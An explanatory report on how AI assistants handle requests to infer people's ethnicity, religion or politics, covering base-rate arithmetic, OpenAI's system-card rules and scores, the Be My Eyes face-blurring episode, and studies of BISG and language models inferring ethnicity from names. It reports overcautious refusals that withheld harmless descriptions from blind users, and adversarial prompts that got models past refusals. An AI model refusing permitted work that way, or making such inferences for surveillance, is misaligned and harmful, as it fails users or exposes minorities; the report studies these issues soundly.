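# How AI assistants should handle requests to infer people's ethnicity, religion or politics

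## The requests, the possible answers and the arithmetic of error

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People sometimes ask them to work out someone's ethnicity, religion or political views from a name, a photograph, a voice, a piece of writing or a record of behaviour. Some of these requests are harmless, and some could help to get a person arrested. Here are five:

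- "Where does the surname Kowalczyk come from?"
- "This is the woman who just moved in next door. What religion is she?" (with a photograph)
- "Going by everything I've told you this year, how do you think I vote?"
- "Here are the names of 10,000 loan applicants. Add a column with each one's likely ethnicity, so we can check whether the bank turns some groups down more often."
- The same file and the same column, for a police force that wants to know who belongs to a certain minority.

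Explaining that the surname is Polish and comes from the word for a blacksmith doesn't label anyone. A guess about the neighbour does, and she isn't there to object. The voter is asking about himself and can dismiss a bad guess. The lending study needs its column of inferred labels only to calculate a few percentages and could delete it afterwards, whereas the police want the labels themselves. The assistant has little more than the user's word to tell it which of these two purposes the labels will serve.

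A sensitive trait, here, is a person's ethnicity (including race and caste), religion or political views. Attribute inference means using other information about a person to estimate a trait they have not stated. Individual inference attaches the trait to one identifiable person. Aggregate inference estimates the make-up or average outcome of a group without using the label given to any one member. As worded, the lending request involves both, because it would use 10,000 individual inferences to produce an aggregate answer.

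Privacy researchers tend to have cases like the neighbour in mind. In *Position*, a survey of how language models expose personal data, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) list "indirect attribute inference" as one of five kinds of incident, in which a malicious user learns something about a victim who is a bystander. They found that only 5.8% of 1,322 AI privacy papers dealt with it. Their description fits the photograph and the police list, but not the man asking about his own vote or the bank checking itself.

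### What counts as an answer

An assistant can refuse to make the inference, hedge by making it with stated uncertainty and limits, or comply and do the task as asked. Hedging and complying each cover several quite different behaviours.

Suppose the new neighbour in the photograph wears a headscarf. A cautious assistant might describe only what is visible, a dark scarf over the hair and neck, which the user can already see. It might add that many Muslim women cover their hair, as do some Orthodox Christian and Jewish women. These facts about groups make no claim about the neighbour, although the user can easily draw a conclusion about her from them. The assistant might instead estimate the probability that she belongs to a particular religion, or simply name one. Even the probability is an inference about her as an individual, and many users will treat it as a yes.

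With the list of names, the assistant could comply by filling in the column row by row with labels, or with percentages, which become labels as soon as someone keeps the highest figure in each row. It could also write a short program that applies an existing tool such as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a US method that estimates race from surname and place of residence. A rule that covers only the assistant's own guesses would allow this, because the assistant never sees a name or infers anything about anybody, even though 10,000 people have a label once the user runs the program.

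One model can give all three kinds of answer to the same question. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) gave language models the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters and asked for each voter's likely race, allowing "Unknown" as a reply. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave a usable label for 49% of the voters, refused for 21% and answered "Unknown" for 29%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same instruction, labelled about 90% and never refused. Pipal and colleagues point out that the replies alone can't show whether an "Unknown" came from doubt about an ambiguous name or from safety training.

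### Why a model can infer at all

Developers don't need to teach a model which names belong to which religion. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, puts the ability down to ordinary training text: books, news stories and web pages set people's full names beside their ethnicity, faith or nationality, over and over, and a model that learns to predict such text learns the pairing. If that is right, models should do well where a group's names are distinctive and badly where groups share names. Lebanon's voter file, which records each voter's religious sect, offers a check. On a sample drawn equally from seven sects, Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly placed 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters and 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names overlap with those of other sects. (Blind guessing would get about 14%.)

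Dress and dialect presumably work the same way, through captions, transcripts and fiction. So do opinions and tastes. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) cites earlier research linking a preference for brewed tea, lattes or particular bands to traits such as religion and political leaning. It also reports that two language models could reliably identify people's politics from posts on Reddit and Debate.org, including posts that weren't openly political.

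Simple models can find the signal too. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used an off-the-shelf tool to turn Reddit comments into lists of numbers, then trained very simple classifiers on those numbers. The classifiers predicted the writer's gender, age group and country better than a naive guess. None of the three is a sensitive trait in the sense used here, but the mechanism is the same. Agarwalla and Sayer suspect that large assistants also pick up such cues, whatever they reply when asked. They didn't test one, but their guess is reasonable, because training an assistant to decline a question doesn't necessarily remove what it has learned.

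All of this is knowledge, stereotypes included, about which traits tend to occur together. It covers how common each religion is among people called Hussein or people who wear a certain scarf, but it doesn't establish the religion of the person in the photograph.

### Right according to whom?

Whether a guess about someone's race is right depends on which measure of race it is checked against. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) borrows a scheme from sociology that splits "race" into several measurements, including the identity a person would give in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race other people take them for, and the race they believe other people take them for. These can differ for the same person, and they suit different purposes. Researchers studying voting behaviour want self-identification, while those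 studying discrimination usually want observed race, because an employer who rejects an application is reacting to what he reads into the name, whatever box the applicant would tick.

Studies of AI inference use both kinds of label and report agreement with either as accuracy. The North Carolina voters stated their own race when they registered. In another part of the same paper, a research assistant coded the race of 300 political scientists from public profiles, could not decide for 63 of them, and agreed with a second coder on 86.7% of the codeable cases that both looked at. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) describes annotators who judged ethnicity mainly from people's selfies, supported by what those people wrote about themselves. A model that scores 90% against labels like these matches the annotators' judgments 90% of the time,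 but it may be right about the people themselves more or less often than that.

According to the US research that *Simulating the impact of perception bias on social contact surveys* (2025) draws on, observers misidentify members of some racial groups at significant rates, even in health care. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), on racial categories in face datasets, cites evidence that annotators' own identity affects how they classify others.

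Self-identification can also be unreliable. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face-recognition dataset built from videos of politicians, uses the race each politician officially declared, but warns that electoral quotas and public funding may influence the declaration. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, notes that a self-described liberal in conservative Mississippi might well count as a conservative in Massachusetts. The sect in a Lebanese voter's record is an administrative fact and may not match the voter's beliefs.

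Self-identification is still the better standard for claims about a particular person's ethnicity, religion or politics. Faith and political conviction are largely for the person to report. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) give a further reason to prefer self-reported labels for ethnicity, which is that assigning someone to a group from outside can itself do harm.

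### The arithmetic of small groups

In the police version of the list, suppose the minority makes up 2% of the population (its base rate) and the 10,000 names are a fair sample. Suppose also that the method is good, correctly labelling 90% of members (its recall) and 90% of non-members.

| | Flagged as members | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Non-members | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
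| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The method flags 1,160 people, and 180 of them are members. That is 15.5%. The other 980 are the 10% of errors among a very large number of non-members, and they swamp the correct hits. As a formula, with r for recall, f for the share of non-members wrongly flagged and b for the base rate:

share of flags that are correct = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)) = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) ≈ 0.155

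Statisticians call this share of correct flags precision, or positive predictive value. It would stay low even if the method were somewhat better. For even half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the method would have to be right about more than 98% of non-members. Its 90% accuracy is no reassurance, because a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate on this list.

Less accurate methods do worse. *How accurate is your gaydar?* (2011), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a calculation based on studies in which people guessed who was gay. They were right about 65% of the time on samples that were half gay and half straight. If 5% of people are gay and the guessers do equally well on gay and straight people, a guess of "gay" about a random person is correct 9% of the time.

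Estimates about a group can be accurate even when the method makes too many errors to classify individuals reliably. Counting the flags would put the minority at 11.6% of the list, nearly six times its true share of 2%. An analyst who knows the method's error rates can correct this by subtracting the 10% false-flag rate from 11.6% and dividing the result by 0.8, the difference between the 90% hit rate and the 10% false-flag rate. This gives the correct share of 2%, although five in six flags are still wrong. Fabris and colleagues demonstrated two methods that estimated differences between groups precisely while classifying individuals poorly. They consider the poor classification an advantage because it makes the methods harder to use against a person.

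The analyst has to know the method's error rates for the population being studied. If the method wrongly flags 11% of non-members but the analyst assumes 10%, the same correction gives 3.2% instead of 2%.

### Three numbers called accuracy

Researchers often test on a balanced sample, with equal numbers from each group, so that small groups count as much as large ones. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but a user can't tell from the results how often a method will be right about the next person they apply it to.

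Pipal and colleagues computed both figures for a tool that looks up surnames in US census tables. The tool was right about 63.5% of North Carolina voters in a sample with 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters. When the same labels were reweighted to the make-up of the US population, accuracy rose to 80.1%, because the tool labels 95.7% of White voters correctly but 16.7% of Black voters, and the United States has far more White voters. The higher figure describes a real population, but it makes the tool's failure on Black voters harder to see.

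A method that labels too many people as the majority group can still have high accuracy on the whole population. In one of Dasanaike's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, set to reason at length, labeled 91% of people White in a sample split evenly among four groups, and got 33% right. Always answering "White" would be right for 25% of that sample and about 61% of the US population.

Kosinski's widely cited figure of 72% for reading politics from faces is the share of liberal–conservative pairs in which an algorithm correctly picked out which was which, a measure called AUC (area under the curve). *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, explains that AUC measures how well a tool ranks people and does not directly measure how often its flags are correct. A user with one photograph has no pair to compare. If the algorithm's scores follow two bell curves of equal width,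 and half the faces are liberal and half conservative, 72% on pairs works out at about 66% on single faces. Kosinski's dating-site sample also left out everyone who had chosen "Centrist" or said they didn't know, together more than two-fifths of the answers. Both of the algorithm's possible answers would be wrong for these people.

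## OpenAI's rules for photographs and voices

OpenAI publishes rules on which inferences about people its models should refuse to make. The rules appear in system cards, the safety reports released with new models, often next to a score for how well the model follows them. They have changed since 2023, and they put race in different categories for photographs and voices.

### Photographs: GPT-4V

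GPT-4V was a version of the GPT-4 language model that could accept photographs as well as text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), it refused to identify people in pictures or to say whether two pictures showed the same person. It also refused most requests for sensitive traits, including age and race. It refused to make ungrounded inferences, which OpenAI defined as conclusions that the user's image and text don't justify. OpenAI's examples include "What job does she have?" but not questions about religion or politics. A guess at either from an ordinary snapshot would still fit the definition.

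OpenAI banned answers about race because of the harm they could do, not because the model was bad at them. It had tested GPT-4V on public collections of face photographs, asking it to pick the right answer from five, and found it about equally good at identifying race, gender and age. But OpenAI reasoned that a tool can perform equally well on every group and still harm some groups more than others, depending on where people use it.

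The ban on ungrounded inference addressed a different problem. Before release, OpenAI asked outside experts, called red-teamers, to try to provoke bad behaviour from the model. Early versions often produced stereotypes when testers asked them to choose between several options and then explain the choice. When someone asked for advice for a woman in a photograph, the model talked about body weight and body positivity.

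OpenAI turned prompts from this testing into training examples. For a photograph with the question "What is this person's personality type?", the desired answer was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." People reviewed the examples before OpenAI added them to the training data.

After this training, the model refused 100% of the ungrounded-inference requests in OpenAI's internal test. OpenAI also wanted the refusals to be short, and the share in the desired style rose from 7.5% to 50%. The rest were longer than OpenAI wanted, which is a much smaller fault than guessing at someone's personality.

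A model can score 100% on a test like this by refusing nearly every question about people. The evaluations that OpenAI listed for photographs of people didn't check for that. For race, they measured accuracy but didn't test refusals. OpenAI called its refusals "fairly broad but imperfect" and said it hoped later models could answer questions about people where the risk was low.

### Blind users and missing faces

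Some of the people disadvantaged by this caution were blind. In March 2023, Be My Eyes, a company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing Be My AI, a tool built on GPT-4V. It described photographs that users took or found online. Nearly 200 people took part at first. By September, 16,000 people were asking for 25,000 descriptions a day.

Jonathan Mosen, who is blind and runs an employment agency, used an app with OpenAI's model in a hotel bathroom to tell the shampoo from the conditioner. The Deccan Herald reported in July 2023 that the app had then stopped describing people's faces to him and displayed a notice that it had obscured them for privacy. OpenAI worried that the model could recognise some public figures, when places such as Illinois and Europe require consent to use biometric information, and that it might comment on someone's gender or emotional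 state. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, added that the model might invent a name for a person "on the threshold of being famous".

In September the restriction got tighter. David Redmond, who used the app, found that it now rejected any image with a face in it. After the block ended, the app described one of his pictures as a young man in a Hollister T-shirt beside a lake, with a small boat and misty mountains behind him. A week earlier, it would not have described even the scenery. A filter that rejects whole images withholds harmless details along with risky ones, while a trained model may be able to separate them.

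Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) answered the complaints. The company wanted "basic facial and human descriptions", so that blind people could check their own appearance and enjoy family photographs. It wasn't asking for facial identification, which it agreed raised difficult legal issues. Face descriptions came back the next morning, according to Redmond, and the company's chief executive would only confirm that the feature was working. Redmond was glad to have it back but thought the privacy concerns were real. The tool had once given him a person's name without his asking.

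A week after the statement, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4V card that it was designing ways for Be My Eyes to describe people's features without naming anyone. It hoped to find a way "someday" for blind users to identify people too. The testers seem to have had some influence on the outcome. Wiberg (2024), in *An Important Message for All Users of the Be My Eyes App*, quotes the company's vice chair, Bryan Bashin, who is blind himself, as saying that their feedback convinced OpenAI to allow fuller facial descriptions. (Wiberg founded the company, so this is its own account.)

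OpenAI left open the harder questions of whether a model should identify a public figure such as Alan Turing from a picture, whether it should infer gender, race or emotions, and whether visually impaired people should get special consideration.

The testers argued for equal access to what a sighted person learns by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. That plainly includes skin colour, hair and clothing. It arguably includes the race most people would take someone for, since sighted people form that impression whether they mean to or not. It doesn't include the person's own account of their race, or their religion or politics, because a sighted person doesn't learn those by looking.

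A description of visible features therefore meets most of the request without a label, but it may not be enough for some blind users. "Light brown skin and dark wavy hair" may mean little to someone who has never seen either, and such a user could reasonably ask what most people would assume. An honest answer would describe that assumption ("many people would probably read him as South Asian") and leave open whether it was right. This caveat matters more than usual because a blind user can't check the answer against the picture.

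### Voices: GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in 2024, could listen to speech directly and answer aloud. Its voice feature made it possible to ask the same sort of question about someone in a recording. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) the company split such questions into two categories and gave each its own answer:

| | Ungrounded inference | Sensitive trait attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The trait could not be determined from the audio alone | The trait could plausibly be determined from the audio alone |
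| Examples | Race, religious beliefs, political attributes, occupation, intelligence, criminal history | Accent, nationality |
| Trained answer | Refuse | Hedge |

If a user asks about a speaker's accent, the model should answer with something like "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." If the user asks how intelligent the speaker is, the model should refuse.

OpenAI measured both halves of the rule with a single score. An early version of GPT-4o behaved correctly 60% of the time, and the released version did so 84% of the time. The remaining 16% could be guesses about race and religion, needless refusals to discuss an accent, or a mixture of the two, and these errors have very different consequences.

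OpenAI reported a related test in more detail. GPT-4o should refuse to identify a speaker by voice but should still name the source of a famous quotation, so if a stranger reads out "four score and seven years ago", it should answer Abraham Lincoln. The released model scored 0.98 where it should refuse and 0.83 where it should answer, so its usual mistake was too much caution. For traits, OpenAI gave only one combined score, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was more often too cautious or not cautious enough.

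### Can the input settle the question?

OpenAI's card for photographs listed race as a sensitive trait, separate from ungrounded inference, while its card for voices lists race as an ungrounded inference. The difference had no practical effect in GPT-4V, which was supposed to refuse both. GPT-4o, however, is supposed to refuse ungrounded inferences and hedge its answers about sensitive traits. If OpenAI applied the voice definitions to photographs, race would probably become a trait the model hedges on, since the company's own tests treated it as something a model can read from a face. The model would then give a hedged guess at a stranger's race from a photograph but refuse to guess from the same person's voice.

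That might be defensible, depending on what "determined" means, because a face usually gives more evidence of race than a voice. Either can support a guess about how other people would classify someone, but neither can establish how that person would describe their own race.

Nationality fits poorly in the answerable category. A woman who grew up in Glasgow may hold a Pakistani passport, and a man with a strong Polish accent may have been British for thirty years. Speech mostly reflects where and among whom someone learned to talk, so it is evidence of ethnicity as well as nationality. OpenAI's model answer avoids the problem by describing how the speaker sounds without claiming anything about citizenship. A better rule would allow descriptions of accents and treat nationality with the same caution as race.

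The definition also doesn't match the list of examples, because the definition depends on what the evidence can show, while the list covers whole traits. Suppose a speaker says, "I took the kids to mass on Sunday." The recording contains decent evidence of her religion, yet religious belief is on the list of things to refuse. If she says outright that she's Catholic, repeating it isn't an inference. OpenAI's rule on identifying speakers makes an exception for this kind of evidence, letting the model name someone whom the content of the recording explicitly identifies. The same exception would make sense for religion and politics, and for a photograph of someone wearing a party's campaign badge.

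In such cases the rule is stricter than its own definition. It can also be too permissive, because a well-grounded inference can still do harm. OpenAI names surveillance as a risk of sensitive trait attribution, the category in which the model does answer. If nearly everyone with a certain accent belongs to one minority, an official with recorded calls could use the model's answers about accent to identify members of that minority. Hedges such as "they sound like" would do little to hinder him, and a more reliable model would be more useful to him.

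The same thing happens as a user supplies more information. A guess at a new neighbour's religion from one photograph is ungrounded. If the user adds her full name, her home town and a year of her social media posts, the guess may become a good one. The GPT-4V definition would then no longer cover it, because the definition refers to "the information the user has provided", although the neighbour's interest in being left alone hasn't changed.

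So the question works well as a minimum test. An assistant shouldn't estimate intelligence or criminality from a voice for any user, because the answer would be unreliable whatever the purpose. When the evidence is good enough to support an inference, the assistant still has to consider who the subject is and what could happen to them if the inference is right. OpenAI's older rule on race in photographs took some account of this, because it applied to a trait that the model could often identify correctly.

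### Scores since 2025

In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length before they answer, OpenAI (2025) returned to photographs. It tested them and the older o1 with ordinary prompts and with adversarial ones, which try to get round the refusal. The scores show how often each model behaved as intended:

| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary prompts | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
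| Ungrounded inference, adversarial prompts | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Person identification, ordinary prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person identification, adversarial prompts | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The models rarely failed on plain requests, but o4-mini made an ungrounded inference in response to almost one in five adversarial ones. The adversarial row is more relevant to large-scale misuse, because someone who wants to label 10,000 faces has every reason to look for a wording that works and reuse it.

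The scores may not cover race. OpenAI said it trained the model to refuse requests for identification and ungrounded inference, but it did not mention sensitive traits, which the GPT-4V card had listed as a separate category. The examples of ungrounded inference are again questions about a person's job and about who looks more dangerous. A model could pass such a test and still answer a question about a stranger's ethnicity.

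OpenAI then adopted different image tests. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), on a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, introduced a set covering hate, extremism, illicit behaviour, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not inferences about the person in the picture. OpenAI reused the set for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). In September 2026 it was still the basis of the vision section in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

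This doesn't mean that OpenAI dropped the rule. It has retired other tests because its models had become too good at them for the scores to be informative. The ordinary prompts on ungrounded inference were close to that point, though the adversarial ones weren't. The newer image scores therefore don't show how these models respond to a question about the neighbour's religion.

The situation is similar for voices. For OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the voice models launched in July 2026, red-teamers tried to get the models to identify speakers and their sensitive traits, but OpenAI published no score for either. The larger model scored 0.96 on personal data, using difficult prompts from real users, but OpenAI did not explain whether guessing a speaker's ethnicity would count as a failure. The *GPT-Live System Card* therefore does not update the 0.84 from 2024.

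Two other changes may affect users' answers more. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved away from training models either to help fully or to refuse outright. Its newer method, safe-completion, assesses whether the answer is safe and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within that limit. OpenAI had biology and cybersecurity in mind, but the method also suits photographs of people well. Instead of refusing, the model could describe the neighbour's headscarf and say that a picture can't establish what she believes.

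OpenAI's other change is a rule that ChatGPT agent should not go online to "fetch or infer" personal data that people strongly expect to stay private. An agent can gather evidence itself, so a rule based only on what the input can show would restrain it very little. The newer rule depends on the subject's expectations, so it would still apply if the agent could work out the answer correctly. In OpenAI's test, the agent correctly refused privacy-invading tasks 98.5% of the time. It also passed all ten manual tests in which a user wanted it to make a high-stakes decision, such as one about housing, employment or credit, from highly sensitive personal data. Ten is a small number, but these tests at least take into account what the user means to do with the information.

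### Other developers and photographs of people

Anthropic's 2024 rule for Claude was about recognising people. Willison (2024) quotes it from the app's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Claude had to respond "as if it is completely face blind", never naming a person from their face or implying that it recognised them. If the user gave a name, Claude could discuss that person without confirming that the picture showed them.

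The passage is about identity and doesn't settle what to do about race or religion. A face-blind person can't recognise friends by their faces but can see that somebody has dark skin or is wearing a turban. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the page where the company publishes these prompts, says that updates to them don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Those products would depend instead on Claude's training and their own developers' instructions.

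In a small test in July 2025, minimaxir (2025) gave several models a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, walking with his wife, Priscilla Chan, and asked for their names from left to right. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't help. Claude Sonnet 4 described two people walking along a street and said it couldn't identify them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named both correctly. Meta's Llama 4 Scout named both but in the wrong order, and a model from the French company Mistral mistook Chan for Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. The results suggest that Google and Meta didn't train Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout to refuse identification the way OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models. However, one picture of a very famous couple can't show what the models would do with a stranger, and all of them have since had successors.

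Claude's reply was more useful than GPT-4.1's because it described the scene. It is less clear whether the reply was candid. The user can't tell whether "I cannot identify who they are" describes a real inability or results from training to behave as if there were one. An assistant that declines to guess a stranger's religion from a photograph avoids this problem, because it can truthfully say that the picture doesn't show what she believes.

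Refusing to name people also helps protect their sensitive traits. With a name, a user may be able to find a wedding announcement, a party membership or a profile that mentions a church, without inferring anything from the face. The refusal doesn't help if the user already knows the name or can easily find it, as the man asking about his new neighbour could by looking at her letterbox.

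## Estimating ethnicity and religion from names

A person's name gives some evidence of their ethnicity, and often of their religion. Researchers relied on such evidence long before language models existed. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) cites a 1983 list of distinctive American Jewish surnames, one of several lists researchers have used to find members of a particular group. The standard American method today, BISG, combines a person's surname with their address. It needs a table of surnames, some census data and a little arithmetic.

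### How BISG works

BISG starts from the surname. For every surname that appears at least 100 times in the census, the US Census Bureau publishes the share of bearers who belong to each of several racial groups. BISG then adjusts those shares according to where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The last term is the share of that race's national population that lives in the place. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst multiplies the two numbers for each race, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

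Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. One of them lives in an area that is home to 0.05% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Relative share of the group living in the area | 1 | 5 |
| Product | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| Product divided by the total of 2.60 | 23% | 77% |

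The surname alone pointed to White, and the address turns that into a 77% chance that the person is Black.

The last term of the formula is easy to confuse with the racial make-up of the area. The United States has nearly five times as many White as Black residents, so the area in the example would have about equal numbers of each. Living there is still strong evidence that a person is Black, because the area has a far higher share of Black residents than the country as a whole. The surname figures already reflect the fact that most Americans are White, so it would be a mistake to leave the estimate at 60% White because the area is evenly split.

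The formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, plus one assumption. Bayes' rule by itself gives

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race, surname) / P(place | surname)

The denominator is the same for every race, so it drops out when the analyst scales the results. The middle term is the chance that a person of a given race *and surname* lives in the place. Nobody publishes that for every surname, so BISG replaces it with P(place | race). This assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live, which is only roughly true. For example, Filipino and Hmong surnames both belong mostly to Asian Americans, but the two communities are concentrated in different cities.

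BISG came out of health research at RAND, an American research institute. Health plans wanted to know whether they treated some groups worse than others, but they often had no record of their members' race. Elliott, Fremont and colleagues (2008), in *A New Method for Estimating Race/Ethnicity and Associated Disparities*, combined surnames and addresses to fill the gap. A year later, Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, added the Census Bureau's newer surname table, which made the method BISG. (Some political scientists credit it to a 2016 article by Imai and Khanna, which applied it to voter files.)

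Elliott and colleagues tested the 2009 version on 1,921,133 members of a national health plan. Its estimates correlated at 0.76 with members' self-reported race. The surname table supplied about three-quarters of the method's explanatory power. The largest improvements over the 2008 version were for Black and Asian members, while Native American and multiracial members remained hard to identify.

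### A language model against BISG

BISG needs a surname table and a map of where each group lives, which few countries have. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, January 2026) tested whether a language model could infer ethnicity without them. The prompt was "Classify the race/ethnicity of this person based on their name and location," followed by the name, the location and a list of permitted categories. Dasanaike gave the models no worked examples and set them to return their most likely answer every time.

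The main test used voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. Dasanaike drew 10,000 voters from each state, 2,500 from each of four groups. In Florida, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash labelled 83.8% of the voters correctly, and BISG labelled 68.2% correctly. In North Carolina the scores were 83.5% and 68.9%. Most of the difference came from Black and Asian voters, as the Florida recall figures show. The last column comes from Dasanaike's October paper, a longer study that repeated the test with a stronger version of BISG.

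| Florida voters correctly labelled | Gemini 3.0 Flash | BISG (surname, county) | BISG (full name, county) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Black | 81.7% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 48.5% | 60.4% |
| All four groups, equally weighted | 83.8% | 68.2% | 78.0% |

BISG scores lower on the balanced sample than it would on a real list of voters, because it labels White voters far better than Black or Asian ones, and about 60% of voters in these two states are White. The surname table reflects the real population, in which a person with an ambiguous name is more often White than Black, so BISG tends to label such people White. That is sensible for ordinary voters but causes more errors in a sample with as many Black voters as White ones. On a set of local officials, about 65% of them White, BISG scored 84.5% and Gemini 90.4%, a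 gap of about 6 points, compared with nearly 16 among Florida voters.

The January comparison was also uneven because Gemini was given the whole name and BISG only the surname. Many Black and White Americans share surnames, so first and middle names matter a lot. When BISG could use them too, its Florida score rose to 78.0%, which cut Gemini's lead to about 6 points. With only the surname and county, Gemini scored 76.0%, still about 8 points better than BISG with the same information. The address added little, as Gemini classified 82.8% of Florida voters correctly with the full name and no county.

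A model could score well by remembering the voters instead of inferring anything. North Carolina posts its voter file online, so the file may well have been in the training data. Dasanaike tested for this in several ways for the October paper. In one test, Gemini was about as accurate on people who first registered in 2025, after its training data ended, as on people who had registered by 2010 (81.8% and 84.5%, with 400 voters in each group). In another, Dasanaike shuffled first names and surnames within each racial group to create people who were not in any of the voter files, and Gemini labelled them at least as accurately as the real voters. Among voters whose surnames are too rare for the census table, Gemini got 86.5% right, while BISG, which had only their addresses, got 42.9%.

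So Gemini was applying general knowledge about names. This is more worrying for privacy than if it had remembered specific people, because it works on people who have never appeared online.

### Distinctive names and shared names

On Lebanon's voter file, the same approach was much more accurate for some sects than for others. In Dasanaike's January test, Gemini correctly labelled 64.3% of 3,500 voters from seven sects. It was right for 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters and 86.4% of Shia voters, many of whom have names such as Hussein and Ali. For the sect that the January paper calls Roman Catholic, it was right 12.2% of the time, slightly worse than random guessing.

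Part of that failure may come from a bad label. The October paper calls the same sect Greek Catholic, or Melkite, and Gemini reached 34.2% with that label. The Arabic name for Lebanon's Greek Catholics contains the word *Rum*, literally "Roman", which refers to the Byzantine Empire. When the label is "Roman Catholic", a model has to assign a Melkite voter to a different church to be scored as correct.

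India produced both the best result and some of the weakest. Some seats in its parliament are reserved for members of the Scheduled Castes (Dalit communities that others once treated as "untouchable") and some for members of the Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities). Gemini correctly identified the group of 129 out of 130 MPs in these seats (99.2%). The test was easier than it sounds because there were only two possible answers, always answering "Scheduled Caste" would have scored 64%, and a model may already know who a national politician is.

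Dasanaike then tested much less famous people, using all four of India's official caste categories and 300 people in each test. Gemini correctly classified 74.0% of landowners in the state of Bihar but only 57.0% of elected village heads in Rajasthan. Many Dalits in Bihar have well-known caste surnames, such as Paswan and Dusadh, and Gemini identified 73 of the 75 Dalits in that sample. In Rajasthan, where names carry fewer signs of caste, it identified 36 of 75.

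Dasanaike compared Gemini's totals for each group with official figures in six countries, using samples of 500 to 1,000 names. Gemini put India's Muslims at 13.9% of the population, compared with 14.2% in the census. It put Armenia's Yezidis, a small religious and ethnic minority, at 1.0%, compared with an official 1.2%, but 1.0% of a sample this size is only five to ten people. In Uganda it put the largest group, the Baganda, at 24.7% instead of 16.5%, probably because it assigned ambiguous names to them. It found almost none of Costa Rica's Indigenous people, who mostly have Spanish names. Because individual errors can cancel out in a total, these figures are weaker evidence than the tests on voters with known labels.

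More capable models don't solve the problem of shared names. In the October paper, Dasanaike ran 35 models on voters from four states, and some recent OpenAI models scored below the much older GPT-4o. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, beat the full-name version of BISG in all four states.

### Who gets the wrong label

BISG's mistakes are not random, which makes its 78% success rate harder to work with. *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2023) found that BISG is most likely to label members of minorities as White when they live in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas.

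This follows from the formula. Suppose the person in the earlier example, whose surname and address gave a 77% chance of being Black, moves to a suburb whose share of the country's White residents is five times its share of the country's Black residents. The products are now 3.0 for White and 0.4 for Black, so her estimated chance of being Black falls to 12%, though only her address has changed. Rich neighbourhoods in the United States tend to be disproportionately White, so BISG makes this mistake most often with well-off Black people.

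Among North Carolina's Black voters, the error rate rose from about 40% in the poorest neighbourhoods to over 65% in the richest. Dasanaike's January paper reported no such pattern for Gemini. But in the wider October test, Gemini only roughly halved the link between income and mislabelling for Black voters in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, and didn't reduce it in Florida. It didn't help with Hispanic voters either, because those with White-sounding names tend to live in wealthier places, and ignoring the address doesn't correct errors caused by the name.

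Marriage causes another error, mainly for women. Most married American women take their husband's surname, and if he belongs to another group, the surname indicates his group rather than hers. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used the records of more than 38 million voters in six states to test a version of BISG that includes first names. It correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women.

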